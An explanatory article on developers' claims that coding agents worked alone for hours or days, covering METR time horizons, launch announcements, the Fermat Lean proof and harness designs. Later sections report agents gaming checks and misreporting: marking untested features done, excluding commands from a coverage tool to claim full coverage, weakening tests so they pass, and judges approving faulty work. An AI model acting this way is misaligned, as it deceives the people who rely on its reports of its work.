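# Developer reports of coding agents working alone for hours or days

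## What does it mean that an agent worked for thirty hours?

A coding agent is a language model that can read and edit files, run commands and act on the results in a loop. Since 2025, the companies that develop these agents have reported that some of them worked largely alone for seven hours, thirty hours or more than a week to build an application, a compiler or a web browser, or to move a large program from one programming language to another. The reported hours count different things, although readers naturally take them as a measure of what an agent can do. Some are elapsed time, some are the combined time of many agents working in parallel, and some are the time a human programmer would have needed for the same job.

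A language model by itself only takes in text and produces text. The software around it, called the harness, carries out the actions the model requests. When the model writes a request to run a program's tests, the harness runs them and adds the output to the model's next input. The model then writes a correction to a file and another request to run the tests. This repeats until the model writes a closing message instead of a request, or the agent reaches a limit on time or on tokens, the word fragments that models process.

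The choice of harness can affect an agent's results. METR, a Berkeley non-profit that tests what AI models can do, calls the harness a scaffold. When it released a new task suite, Time Horizon 1.1, in January 2026, METR (2026) described moving its tests from its own software to a public framework called Inspect. It compared five models on the same tasks before and after the move, and two of them, OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3, did significantly better in the old software.

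A model can take into account only a limited amount of text at once, called its context window, and many hours of file listings and test output can overfill it. A long project may therefore need several sessions. A session is one continuous conversation between a model and its tools, and it ends when the model stops or when the harness or a person restarts it. The harness can save notes between sessions and hand them to the next one. A run is all the work that one or more agents do on one project from start to stop, however many sessions it takes. How long a run lasts depends partly on the harness. Even a weak model could run for a month if the harness restarted it after every stop.

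### Clock time, agent-hours and task length

Clock time is the number of hours between the start and end of a run. Agent-hours are clock time multiplied by the number of agents working at once. Task length is the time a skilled person would need for the same task, and it need not be related to how long the agent took.

Three invented cases show how much these can differ. In the first, an agent repairs a small fault in a program whose tests are very slow. It changes a line, runs the tests, waits, changes another line, waits again, and finishes after ten hours. A person would have done half an hour of work and gone home while the tests ran. In the second, ten agents work at the same time, each converting one file to a new format. Each file takes an agent an hour and would take a person an hour too. In the third, a single agent writes a program in twenty minutes that would take a person ten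 hours.

| Case | Clock time | Agent-hours | Task length |
|---|---|---|---|
| One agent, slow tests | 10 hours | 10 | about half an hour |
| Ten agents, one file each | 1 hour | 10 | 1 hour, ten times over |
| One agent, one long program | 20 minutes | one third | 10 hours |

A company could truthfully describe the repair with the slow tests as ten hours of autonomous work, although it is the least impressive of the three. The long program is the most impressive, but its running time alone would make a poor headline. Running time also depends on things unrelated to ability. On servers half as fast, the same model would take roughly twice as long to produce the same text. METR says on its results page, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, that it does not publish how long agents take on its tasks because the time varies so much with the company serving the model and the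 exact set-up.

The entry "1 hour, ten times over" follows METR's convention. METR counts a task as a coherent piece of work that cannot be trivially split into independent parts, so it treats a thousand one-hour mathematics problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times. Its typical task of several hours is debugging a complex system in which each repair exposes a new fault that makes sense only to someone who remembers what came before. Adding up the human hours instead would give the ten files a task length of ten hours. For a large software project, which is only partly separable, the two ways of counting can give very different answers.

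OpenAI's figures on its own research staff illustrate the difference between total agent-hours and the length of a single task. According to iXBT's *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026), a Russian news report, OpenAI counts eight hours of continuous AI work as one agent workday, and the number of agent workdays per researcher per day rose from 0.5 to 5.7. The higher figure is about 46 agent-hours per day, which is possible only because researchers run several agents at once. By mid-October 2026, more than two thirds of them were running at least four agents together, and over a tenth at least sixteen.

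OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) sorts research tasks by how many hours the company estimated each would take a person. In October, agents completed 46% of the two-to-four-hour tasks without help, and 35% of the four-to-eight-hour ones. Agents still failed to finish most of these tasks alone, even though the average researcher had nearly six workdays of agent labour running every day.

### What METR's time horizon measures

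The best-known measure of task length is METR's time horizon. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa et al., 2025) introduced it and defined a model's 50% time horizon as the time people typically take to complete tasks that the model has a 50% chance of completing.

METR first establishes how long each task takes a person. It hires professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, with about five years of experience on average, gives them generally the same instructions and tools as the agents, and asks them to finish as quickly as they can. The task's length is the geometric mean of the times from successful attempts. These choices affect the result. In a note on the measure's limitations (METR, 2026), one of the paper's main authors estimated that an ordinary average would raise the human times by about 25%, and pointed out that top engineers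 would be faster than the people METR hired.

The tasks would take a human programmer from a few seconds to about thirty hours. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) describes one of about eight hours, in which the programmer has to speed up a Python tool for testing trading strategies by moving its calculations onto a graphics chip without losing any function. In a task of about thirty hours, the programmer has to repair the control program of a four-wheeled robot so that it follows curves quickly although its wheels slip. Of the 31 tasks in Time Horizon 1.1 that take eight hours or more, METR had timed people on only five and relied on estimates for the rest. In November, METR published new measurements in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon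 Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), these include tasks that would take people far longer than the old ones.

Once the tasks have lengths, METR gives the agent six independent attempts at each and scores the results automatically. It also checks for attempts that satisfied the scoring program without doing the task. It then fits a logistic curve, an S-shaped curve that runs from near-certain success on very short tasks to near-certain failure on very long ones. If t is the task length, the predicted chance of success is

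p(t) = 1 / (1 + exp(b · ln t − a))

where a and b are two numbers that METR fits for each model. The 50% time horizon is the task length at which p equals one half, which happens when ln t = a / b. The 80% time horizon is the length at which p equals 0.8, which happens when ln t = (a − ln 4) / b. The 80% horizon is therefore the 50% horizon divided by 4 to the power 1/b, and the ratio between the two depends only on b, the steepness of the curve. When b is 1, the 80% horizon is a quarter of the 50% horizon. Because the curve has only two adjustable numbers, the two horizons are not independent measurements. A model that improves on the hardest tasks can even end up with a lower 80% horizon, as the January note concedes, since better results at the far end make the fitted curve flatter.

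A model with a 50% horizon of two hours succeeds about half the time across tasks of that length, but its chance on any one of them may be far from even. METR looked at how GPT-5, whose horizon it then put at about 2 hours 17 minutes, did on tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and three hours. The agent succeeded every time on about a third of them, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. The horizon also depends on the kind of work. Most of METR's tasks are well-specified software problems that require no knowledge of an existing project, so METR compares a two-hour horizon to what a new hire or freelancer could do in two hours, rather than what someone who knows the code could do. On tasks that require a model to operate a computer by looking at the screen, METR found horizons 40 to 100 times shorter.

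The time horizon also does not measure how long a model can keep running, as METR states on its results page. Agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete, the page adds. The January note describes the horizon as the amount of serial human labour that a model can replace with a 50% chance of success. Looser descriptions are common. Epoch AI's *METR Time Horizons*, a page by a research group that tracks AI progress, first relates the horizon to the longest task a model can complete. This leaves out the success rate, though the page explains the method correctly further down.

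### Claude Sonnet 4.5: thirty hours and two hours

Anthropic released Claude Sonnet 4.5 in September 2025. In *Introducing Claude Sonnet 4.5*, the company wrote that it had observed the model "maintaining focus for more than 30 hours on complex, multi-step tasks". It did not specify the tasks, the harness, the number of agents or the quality of the output. Anthropic also quoted an unnamed customer who reported more than thirty hours of autonomous coding, with no more detail. Later retellings are more definite. About a year after the release, *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, a podcast transcript from the careers charity 80,000 Hours, described the model building a Slack-style chat application without human intervention. The launch announcement does not mention the application or human involvement.

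METR estimated Sonnet 4.5's 50% time horizon at 122 minutes (95% confidence interval 59 to 252) on its original suite of 170 tasks, Time Horizon 1. When METR reran those tasks on Inspect, the estimate was 164 minutes, with an interval from 71 to 437. These are the only two estimates, because Sonnet 4.5 was not among the 14 models that METR measured again on the enlarged Time Horizon 1.1 suite in January 2026.

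Anthropic's thirty hours and METR's two hours do not contradict each other. Anthropic's figure appears to be clock time, from runs that the company chose to mention. METR's is a task length, at a stated success rate, over a fixed set of tasks, so the ratio between the two figures is meaningless. Even if agents work several times faster than people, thirty hours of running may not amount to a hundred hours or more of human work. METR's remark about speed applies to tasks that agents finished successfully, and Anthropic did not disclose how much of the thirty hours the agent spent waiting or redoing earlier work, or whether the result was sound.

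Even if the thirty hours had been a task length, one success would be consistent with METR's measurement. With a 50% horizon of 122 minutes and a steepness b of 1 (chosen here for easy arithmetic, not METR's fit), the formula gives about a 6% chance of success on a thirty-hour task, or one in sixteen attempts. Whether a single success is surprising then depends on how many attempts the developer made, which Anthropic did not report.

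### The length of a "day"

The word "day" has the same double meaning as "hour". Thirty hours on the clock is a day and a quarter, but thirty hours of task length is almost four working days, because people who write about task length count in working time. Lee counts a week as 40 hours of labour, and METR counts a month as 167.

"Reliably" also needs to be defined by a success rate. According to the January note, some tasks are worth automating only if the agent succeeds at least 98% of the time, because failures have serious consequences and errors are hard to spot. It adds that measuring a 99% horizon would take around 300 very diverse tasks at each length. In practice, discussions use success rates of 50% and 80%. The kind of work matters as much as the percentage. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, the writer Ramez Naam puts the 80% task length for real work inside Google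 at about nine minutes.

The day-long ceiling is the claim that the length of task agents can handle reliably stops growing, or grows much more slowly, beyond about one day of skilled human work. A day here means about eight hours of human work, not 24 hours on the clock, so an agent that runs overnight or for a week has not necessarily passed the ceiling.

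## Which long runs have developers reported, and what did they disclose?

The best-known claims of 2025 came from product launches, in which companies stated, usually in one sentence, how long a new model had worked on its own. Anthropic did this for Claude Opus 4 in May and Claude Sonnet 4.5 in September, and OpenAI for GPT-5-Codex in September and GPT-5.1-Codex-Max in November.

How reliable a report of a long run is depends on its source. Customer testimonials are praise from companies that use the model, and the developer chooses which ones to print. Internal tests are observed by the developer's own staff, and outsiders cannot inspect them. In a published experiment, the developer releases enough material, above all the finished code, for outsiders to check the result. Newspapers and technology sites mostly paraphrase the developers, though their reporters sometimes add facts from interviews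 and sometimes only use stronger words.

### Claude Opus 4 at Rakuten

Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 on 22 May 2025. Its launch post, *Introducing Claude 4*, said that a customer, the Japanese technology company Rakuten, had tried the model on a "demanding open-source refactor running independently for 7 hours". On the product page, *Claude Opus 4* (2025), Rakuten's general manager for AI, Yusuke Kaji, put the time at "nearly seven hours". Anthropic quoted fourteen customers on that page, and only Kaji gave a running time.

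Anthropic's later customer story, *Rakuten accelerates development with Claude Code*, describes the task. Kenta Naruse, a machine learning engineer at Rakuten, asked Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, to add a method of extracting activation vectors to vLLM, a large open-source library for running language models. Activation vectors are the lists of numbers that a model computes internally as it processes text. The agent finished in a single seven-hour run. Naruse said that he wrote no code in that time and "just provided occasional guidance". The new code reproduced the numbers of a reference method with 99.9% accuracy.

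The account names an engineer and a task and reports a numerical check, which is more than readers got with any other launch claim of 2025. Refactoring means reorganising code without changing what it does, but the customer story describes Naruse's task as adding something new. Neither company published his messages to the agent, so his guidance may have been a few words of encouragement or may have steered it out of a dead end. The numerical match is good evidence that the code computes the right thing, but not that it is readable or fits well with the rest of vLLM. Anthropic neither linked to the code nor said whether vLLM's maintainers accepted it.

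Naruse's account, published after the launch, is the most modest. Anthropic's launch post described the run as independent, though it had received occasional guidance. On launch day, VentureBeat accurately reported that the run at Rakuten lasted nearly seven hours. But from that one addition to an existing library, it concluded that AI systems could now handle complex software projects "from conception to completion" while staying focused through an entire workday. Anthropic's customer story also overstated the accuracy result, listing a match between two sets of numbers as "99.9% accuracy on complex code modifications". The product page went further, claiming that Opus 4 completes "days-long engineering tasks" without giving an example.

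### GPT-5-Codex and the unnamed tasks

OpenAI released GPT-5-Codex, a version of GPT-5 trained for its coding agent Codex, on 15 September 2025. OpenAI wrote in *Introducing upgrades to Codex* (2025) that during testing it had seen the model "work independently for more than 7 hours at a time on large, complex tasks", fixing test failures and delivering a successful implementation.

OpenAI did not name a task from this internal test, say how many runs lasted that long, or explain what counted as a successful implementation. If success meant passing tests, the value of that result depends on how thorough the tests were and whether a person or the agent wrote them.

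The post gives an example of a large task, a change to Gitea, an open-source program for hosting code. The change touched 232 files and 3,541 lines to pass one variable through the whole program. The example comes from OpenAI's refactoring benchmark, and OpenAI did not link it to the seven-hour runs. A change like this is spread over many files but is mostly repetitive, so the word "large" can cover very different kinds of work.

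OpenAI also reported that GPT-5-Codex adjusts its effort to the request. On the 10% of OpenAI employees' requests where it generated the most text, it spent twice as long as GPT-5 on reasoning, editing and testing. A model can therefore run longer because it checks its work more, on a task that its predecessor would also have finished, perhaps less carefully.

### Claude Sonnet 4.5 and the chat application

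Anthropic announced its thirty-hour run two weeks later, on 29 September 2025. The launch page does not mention the chat application, which the public learned about from reporters.

The fullest version is in *Anthropic releases Claude Sonnet 4.5 in latest bid for AI agents*, by The Verge's AI reporter, Field. According to Field, the model spent 30 hours "running by itself" to code a chat application similar to Slack or Teams. It wrote about 11,000 lines of code, a figure Field attributed to Anthropic, and stopped only when it had completed the task. Field did not describe seeing or using the application. Field interviewed two of Anthropic's product leads, Dianne Penn and Scott White, but neither had yet tried building software with the new model by describing what they wanted, so they cannot have been speaking from their own use.

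Other reporters gave somewhat different accounts. In Fortune's *Anthropic releases Claude Sonnet 4.5, a model it says can build software*, Nolan (2025) wrote that, according to Anthropic, the model built an entire application in a 30-hour run with "minimal oversight". Unlike "by itself", that phrase allows for a person stepping in now and then. For TechCrunch's *Anthropic launches Claude Sonnet 4.5, its best AI model for coding*, Zeff (2025) spoke to Anthropic's David Hershey, who described runs of up to 30 hours in trials with enterprise customers. At an event held by The Information, Sholto Douglas, who leads Anthropic's technical work on reinforcement learning, said the company itself had used Claude in a recent test to create a workplace chat application similar to Slack.

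*Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 Can Code Autonomously for 30+ Hours* (Crouse, 2025) identifies the customer quoted on the launch page as Sean Ward, chief executive of iGent AI. Anthropic had already quoted the company at the Claude 4 launch.

The thirty-hour figure may come from a single run that several people described loosely, which would make it a record, or from several runs at different companies, which would make it closer to a typical result. Readers cannot tell which, and press coverage did not clarify it. The Decoder's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 is designed to tackle coding tasks* attributed the figure to "internal tests" and described the hours as consecutive, though Anthropic's launch page said neither. On launch day, Slashdot's *New Claude Model Runs 30-Hour Marathon To Create 11,000-Line Slack Clone* condensed Field's report, changing an application akin to Slack into a Slack clone in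 the headline and dropping the words "according to Anthropic" from the summary.

The number of lines is a poor measure of how close the application came to Slack. A messaging program with channels, user accounts and a database can be quite small, while the commercial product also has to work on many kinds of devices, handle file storage and calls, and keep companies' data apart. The line count does allow a rough estimate of how the agent spent its time. If a line of code is ten tokens and the model produces fifty tokens per second, the 11,000 lines would take about 37 minutes to write. The other 29 hours could have gone to planning, reading, testing, rewriting and waiting for programs to finish. This pattern could result from careful testing of every feature, or from the agent repeatedly breaking and repairing its own work.

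With the model, Anthropic released tools to help others attempt something similar, including a memory tool for long runs and the Claude Agent SDK, a toolkit built from the same software as Claude Code. It did not release the application, its code, the prompt or a record of the run at launch. Anthropic also did not say how many agents it used, which matters because the toolkit lets several agents work towards a shared goal.

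### GPT-5.1-Codex-Max: more than a day

OpenAI's *Building more with GPT‑5.1‑Codex‑Max* (19 November 2025) reports that in internal evaluations the company observed the model "work on tasks for more than 24 hours". It adds that the model will keep revising its implementation, fix test failures and "ultimately deliver a successful result". This describes the model's general behaviour and does not quite amount to a statement that the 24-hour runs succeeded.

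OpenAI did explain how such a long run was possible. When the conversation nears the limit of the context window, the Codex software shortens the history, keeps the most important parts and continues. OpenAI had trained the model to work this way. The post also includes a video of the agent refactoring Codex's own command-line program. OpenAI trimmed and sped up the video, and did not say how long the job took.

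The Decoder pointed out that OpenAI had shared no details of the 24-hour workloads. VentureBeat nevertheless said in its headline that the model had already completed a 24-hour task. That wording makes the time the model spent running sound like the length of the task, and it presents an observation that the model kept working as a success. OpenAI was more cautious about the results, writing that it becomes more important for developers to review agents' work before using it as agents take on longer tasks. OpenAI later gave a fuller account of a single Codex run of about 25 hours.

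### Public code and the eleven days on Fermat

In 2026, developers also began to publish what long runs had produced. The web browser built with Cursor's agents, the C compiler that Anthropic's agents wrote and the new version of Bun, a program for running JavaScript, all have public code. Developers continued to publish testimonials too. Rakuten appears again in Anthropic's *Working at the frontier*, this time with agents that work overnight on Claude Fable 5. Anthropic reports that Rakuten's agents close issues roughly ten times faster, but that adding agents does not add human judgement, so progress depends increasingly on a person to supply it.

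In September 2026, Anthropic announced one of the best-documented runs, in which it said Claude had written the first complete computer-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem. The theorem is that no positive whole numbers a, b and c satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is a whole number greater than 2. Andrew Wiles published the first correct proof in 1995. Claude's job was to formalise the argument, which means rewriting it in Lean, a programming language whose checker accepts a proof only if every step follows. The work resembles a software project, with files, dependencies and compilation, and Lean serves as the verifier, a tool that automatically checks whether an agent's work is right.

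Anthropic reported in a companion document, *Formalizing Fermat’s Last Theorem in Lean*, that the run began in the early hours of 7 August and ended on 17 August. Dozens of agents worked in parallel through Prove2Me, a platform designed by the Anthropic researcher Tianyi Peng with colleagues at Columbia University. According to DAPLab (2026), the Columbia laboratory Peng belongs to, the platform's main idea is a single tree of mathematical statements linked by Lean proofs.

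An agent reads the tree to decide which statement to attempt next. Before it starts, other agents usually check that the statement is true as written, which caught several false statements early. The agent then writes a proof, which Lean accepts or rejects, and every other agent can build on an accepted result. Each statement has a description in ordinary language so that agents can find and reuse it. The final proof uses 29,511 theorems and runs to about 13 million lines, or 10.5 million without generated filler code.

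During the run, people wrote no mathematics and no Lean beyond the one-line statement of the goal, though Peng occasionally set priorities, such as by telling the agents to finish a particular theorem soon. People had done far more beforehand, and much of that work predates Anthropic's involvement. The agents followed a published, simplified version of Wiles's argument, used Lean's community library, Mathlib, and adapted 106 files from two earlier formalisation projects.

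Anthropic also disclosed failures, which none of the 2025 launch posts did for their long runs. In the first attempts, the agents made some early progress, then lost track of the project's state and stopped cooperating effectively. The effort succeeded after Anthropic moved it to Prove2Me. About 7% of the final proof's lines, excluding boilerplate, came from the failed attempts. The eleven days begin with the new harness, so they appear to exclude those attempts. Anthropic did not say how many there were or how long they lasted.

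The proof Anthropic reported is on GitHub, and two independent checkers accepted it. One of them also confirmed that the agents proved the same theorem that Mathlib states, not an easier one with the same name. Kevin Buzzard, the mathematician at Imperial College London who leads a multi-year effort to formalise the same theorem, confirmed that the proof assumes nothing beyond the axioms of mathematics. Buzzard holds a five-year grant for that work, according to The Next Web's *The man paid to prove Fermat by hand says Claude did it*. He told the outlet that people can learn nothing about mathematics itself from the result, but a great deal about what formalisation can now do.

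The Fermat proof's correctness does not show that its code is good. The proof is more than five times the size of Mathlib, and Anthropic concedes that it is not yet in a form that Mathlib would accept. The run was also checkable in a way that most software is not, because one line of Lean states exactly what the agents had to prove, and no comparable line exists for a chat application. The run is therefore strong evidence that agents can keep a huge, strictly checked project going for eleven days, but much weaker evidence that they can do the same with software whose users judge its quality.

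### What readers can check

The table shows what the developers published about each run. "No" means that the developer did not provide the item with its announcement.

| Date, developer and run | Clock time | Agents | Output | Prompt | Code | Logs | Cost | Attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| May 2025, Anthropic: Claude Opus 4 at Rakuten | about 7 hours | not stated | new function in vLLM | no | no | no | no | no |
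| Sept 2025, OpenAI: GPT-5-Codex | over 7 hours | not stated | not named | no | no | no | no | no |
| Sept 2025, Anthropic: Claude Sonnet 4.5 | over 30 hours | not stated | chat application, about 11,000 lines (from the press) | no | no | no | no | no |
| Nov 2025, OpenAI: GPT-5.1-Codex-Max | over 24 hours | not stated | not named | no | no | no | no | no |
| Jan 2026, Cursor: browser | about a week | see below | web browser | see below | yes | see below | see below | see below |
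| Feb 2026, Anthropic: C compiler | two weeks | 16 | C compiler | see below | yes | see below | see below | see below |
| 2026, Bun (owned by Anthropic): port | eleven days | see below | Bun in Rust | see below | yes | see below | see below | see below |
| Aug 2026, Anthropic: Fermat | eleven days | dozens | Lean proof, 13 million lines | one-line goal | yes | excerpts | output tokens only | failures admitted, not counted |

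**The prompt** would show how much thinking a person had done before the run began. "Build a chat application like Slack" leaves the design to the agent, while a forty-page specification with a database layout and a finished test suite leaves it mostly the coding. Either could start a thirty-hour run. Even a published prompt can hide how much earlier work the agent relied on. The Fermat goal was a single line of instructions, but it rested on decades of published mathematics.

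Outsiders need the code to judge the quality of an agent's work. If Anthropic had released the chat application's source, a programmer could have run it, looked for security holes and seen how much of it came from existing libraries. The only evidence that the application worked at all is that the agent stopped and Anthropic considered the task complete.

The full logs would show what "autonomous" meant in each case, because they record every message a person sent, every restart and every hour spent waiting. For example, they would show whether Naruse's occasional guidance came twice or forty times. Anthropic published only selected excerpts from the Fermat run. Claude chose most of them, and Anthropic says it has not independently verified the mathematics in them. The excerpts do show that on the morning of the fifth day, the agents' plan estimated one to three weeks for the rest of the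 argument for one major theorem, and the agents finished it that evening.

**The cost** of a run allows comparison with human labour and shows how much the run relied on brute force. Sonnet 4.5 cost $3 per million input tokens and $15 per million output tokens at launch, so a token count for the chat application would have let readers estimate its cost. The run's length alone isn't enough to tell whether it cost tens of dollars or thousands, because an agent that rereads its conversation at every step can use far more input than output. For the Fermat proof, Anthropic reported about six billion output tokens from an internal research model with no list price. At Sonnet 4.5's rate, the output alone would cost $90,000. In a much smaller project, Anthropic's researchers used agents on three personal subscriptions to formalise Vinogradov's theorem on sums of three primes in three days.

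**The number of attempts** is the disclosure most relevant to reliability. At the illustrative 6% chance of success worked out earlier, a developer who made twelve independent attempts would more likely than not have at least one success to announce, and the announcement could be the same for a model that succeeds nine times in ten. None of the four launch claims of 2025 included the number of attempts, so they show that long runs happened but not how often long runs succeed.

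## How does an agent keep going after its memory is full?

At every step, the harness sends the model the whole conversation so far, which is the model's only memory of the project. In a hypothetical agent with a context window of 200,000 tokens, the instructions and necessary files take up 50,000, and every cycle of editing and testing adds 3,000 more. The window is full after fifty cycles. At five minutes per cycle, that takes a little over four hours, so an agent that works for a day has to get past this point several times.

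Many sessions end before the agent's memory is full, because the model judges the work finished, rightly or wrongly, or because it has a question. An agent that asks overnight which database to use may sit idle until someone answers in the morning. Some agents also wait for permission before they run a command.

### Compaction

The simplest way to keep going when the context window is full is compaction, which replaces the earlier part of the conversation with a summary so the same session can continue. OpenAI trained GPT‑5.1‑Codex‑Max to work with compaction. Anthropic also offers developers a milder method, which deletes only old tool output that the agent can fetch again, such as the contents of a file, and keeps the record that the agent opened the file.

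Compaction can lose information for good because, as Anthropic's *Scaling Managed Agents* explains, it is hard to know which tokens later steps will need. For example, an agent might spend an hour discovering that a library's fast mode corrupts dates, then switch that mode off. If the summary records only that dates now work, the agent may switch it back on the next day. Anthropic's hosted agent service keeps a complete log of the session outside the context window, and the harness can fetch any part of it. The log also lets a new copy of the harness take over when the old one crashes. Anthropic published figures on how much faster the service now responds, but none on whether the log reduces agents' mistakes.

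Compaction also does not determine what the agent should do next. Anthropic's *Effective harnesses for long-running agents* (November 2025) reported that even Claude Opus 4.5, running in a loop with compaction, failed to build a production-quality web application when given only a short request such as "build a clone of claude.ai", Anthropic's chat website. The agent tended to attempt the whole application at once and run out of context halfway through a feature. The next session had to guess what had happened and spent much of its time getting the basic application working again. Later in a project, a new session would see that much already worked and declare the job done.

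### Notes for the next session

Anthropic compared the problem to a software project staffed in shifts, where every engineer arrives with no memory of the previous shift. Its solution was to have each session leave written records. The first session gets a special prompt and, instead of building features, writes a progress file, a script that starts the application, and a list of everything the finished product must do. For the chat website, the list had more than 200 entries, each marked as failing and including the steps for testing it.

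In every later session, the agent first reads the progress file and the history of commits, which are saved and labelled changes to the code. It starts the application and checks that the basics still work, for example by opening a new chat and sending a message. Then it picks one unfinished feature, builds it, tests it, commits the change with a description and updates the progress file. If the change turns out badly, the agent can use the commit history to return to a working version.

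The list makes the agent less likely to declare the work finished too soon, because an entry marked as failing is hard to overlook. But the agent could also delete inconvenient entries, so Anthropic firmly told it not to remove or edit the tests and allowed it to change only the field that records whether a feature passes. Anthropic stored the list as JSON, a rigid data format, because the model was less likely to improperly rewrite a JSON file than an ordinary text document.

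The agent still marked features as complete without testing them properly. For example, it might confirm that the server answered a request but miss that a button in the browser did nothing. Anthropic gave it a tool to operate a browser as a user would, and reported a dramatic improvement. But the agent could not see the browser's built-in alert boxes through this tool, and features that relied on them tended to have more bugs. Anthropic did not publish success rates with and without each measure, so the post is better evidence of how agents fail than of how much each one helps.

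### The restart loop

A cruder method skips the special first session. VentureBeat reports that the software developer Geoffrey Huntley wanted to remove the person who has to keep prompting the agent. He published his solution in July 2025 and named it after a character in *The Simpsons*, according to DreamHost's *The Ralph Wiggum Loop, From First Principles*. A short shell script starts the agent with a prompt, waits for it to exit, and starts it again with the same prompt. Each new session has an empty context window, but the files and commit history are as the last session left them.

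Anthropic's *Ralph Loop*, a plugin for Claude Code, intercepts the agent's attempt to end the session and feeds the original prompt back in. The loop ends when the agent prints an agreed phrase, such as "DONE", or reaches a maximum number of rounds. Anthropic recommends the plugin for well-defined projects with clear success criteria, and lists more than 196,000 installs.

The loop solves little beyond the problem of stopping, and the agent still decides when to print the phrase. AI Hero, a website with advice on AI coding, describes a loop meant to write tests for all of a program's commands. After three rounds the agent reported that it had covered every command meant for users. It had classed the internal commands as not meant for users, although the owner used them, and had set the coverage tool to ignore them. In *I mostly stopped using Ralph* (2026), a developer objects that a tool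 in need of oversight is checking its own work. He would still run the loop unattended for dependency updates, simple project set-up and specifications that leave nothing to interpret, which he considers a small part of real work.

### A separate judge

In March 2026, an Anthropic engineer reported in *Harness design for long-running application development* that agents asked to grade their own work tend to praise it confidently even when a person can see that it is mediocre. A second agent that only judges is lenient too, since it is also a language model, but the engineer found it much easier to make a separate judge sceptical than to make the agent that did the work critical of itself.

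His harness had three agents. A planner turned a prompt of one to four sentences into a full specification. A generator built the application one feature at a time. An evaluator clicked through the running program to look for bugs and graded it on product depth, functionality, visual design and code quality. If any grade fell below a fixed threshold, the generator had to try again. Before each feature, the generator and evaluator agreed in writing on what would count as done. The agreement for a video game maker's level editor had 27 criteria.

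The game maker comes closest to a measured comparison in Anthropic's posts. The engineer gave the same one-sentence prompt to a single agent and to the full harness, both using Opus 4.5. The single agent's application looked right, but when he tried to play a game in it, the characters appeared and did not respond to input. The harness produced a more polished application with a game he could play, though his character overlapped a platform after landing on it and later got stuck behind a wall too high to jump. The harness run cost over 20 times as much.

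The comparison used one prompt, with one run of each kind, and the person who designed the harness judged the results. The difference in cost also makes it hard to tell what caused the difference in results. For the same money, Anthropic could have run the single agent twenty times and kept the best application, and nobody knows how that would have compared. The comparison does show that an agent can stop when the application's central feature is broken, with no visible sign of the fault.

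The evaluator also needed a lot of work. In early runs it found real faults, dismissed them as minor, and approved the application. The engineer read its logs, found judgements he disagreed with, and rewrote its instructions over several rounds. So although nobody intervened during the build, a good deal of human judgement went into the harness beforehand. A related experiment on web page design used 5 to 15 rounds of criticism, with runs of up to four hours. He regularly preferred a page from the middle of the run to the last one.

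Simpler versions of the judge now come with the products. In Claude Code, the user types a condition, such as all tests in a folder passing. According to Anthropic's *Keep Claude working toward a goal*, a small, fast model reads the conversation each time the agent stops and decides whether the agent has met the condition, has not met it yet, or never can. If the condition is not yet met, the harness starts another turn and gives the agent the judge's reason as guidance. The judge runs no commands and opens no files, so it sees only what the agent has brought into the conversation. If the agent gets a test to pass by weakening it, the judge may see only that the test passed. Anthropic therefore suggests adding constraints to the condition, such as requiring that no other test file changes.

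OpenAI's Codex has a command of the same name. According to OpenAI's *Follow a goal*, Codex stops when it is confident that it has reached the stopping condition. The model that did the work therefore appears to decide when it is finished, though OpenAI tells users to name the commands that prove progress and to ask for checkpoints and a short progress log.

### A 25-hour Codex run

*Run long horizon tasks with Codex*, OpenAI's most detailed account of a single-agent run, describes an agent that kept the project's memory in four text files outside its context window. In 2026, an OpenAI employee gave GPT‑5.3‑Codex an empty code repository, full access, and the job of building a design tool, a program for laying out the screens of an application. OpenAI reports that the agent, working at its "Extra High" reasoning setting, ran for about 25 hours without interruption, used about 13 million tokens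 and generated about 30,000 lines of code.

| File | Contents | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt | goals, things to leave out, hard constraints, deliverables, the checks that define "done" | keep the target fixed |
| Plan | milestones, each with acceptance criteria and commands to run; intended architecture; notes on decisions | give the agent small steps and stop it from going back and forth |
| Implement | instructions to follow the plan, keep changes narrow and run the checks after each milestone | fix the way of working |
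| Documentation | current status, decisions and reasons, how to run the program, known problems | let a later step, or a person, see where things stand |

The agent worked on one milestone at a time. It wrote the code, then ran a linter (which looks for suspicious patterns), a type checker, the tests and a full build. If any of them failed, the plan required the agent to fix the fault before moving on. The agent then updated the documentation file and started the next milestone.

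The finished tool let users draw and arrange shapes and text, edit the same design in several browser tabs at once, restore earlier versions, leave comments and export a design as code. OpenAI called the result "not perfect or production-ready" but, in the same post, also called it "quality code". The code and planning files are public.

At ten tokens per line, the final program's 30,000 lines come to about 300,000 tokens, a little over 2% of the 13 million total. The rest presumably covers reasoning, reading files, test output and code that the agent later replaced. OpenAI did not say whether the total includes text that the model read more than once, or how often Codex compacted the conversation.

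OpenAI credits the planning files for the run's success, but it did not report a run without them or say whether earlier attempts had failed. The employee says he wrote the specification, plan, constraints and status in the files, but also that his first prompt told Codex to generate the plan from the specification, so it is unclear how much of the planning a person did. The repository started empty, so the agent probably wrote the tests itself, and such tests can only check its own understanding of the specification. OpenAI presented the run next to METR's chart of time horizons, but the 25 hours are clock time, and OpenAI gave no estimate of how long a skilled person would have needed.

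### What newer models do without help

Anthropic's engineer later removed parts of his harness as new models arrived. He first cut it back drastically, but could not reproduce the earlier results or tell which of the missing parts had mattered. He then removed one part at a time. The table compares his findings with the earlier harness, which used Claude Sonnet 4.5.

| Part of the harness | Failure it addresses | Sonnet 4.5 | Opus 4.5 | Opus 4.6 |
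|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fresh sessions with written handovers | wrapping up early as the window fills | essential | dropped | dropped |
| Building one feature at a time | starting too much at once | used | used | dropped |
| Planner | building too little from a short prompt | not used | used | kept |
| Separate evaluator | approving faulty work | not used | after every feature | at the end of the build |

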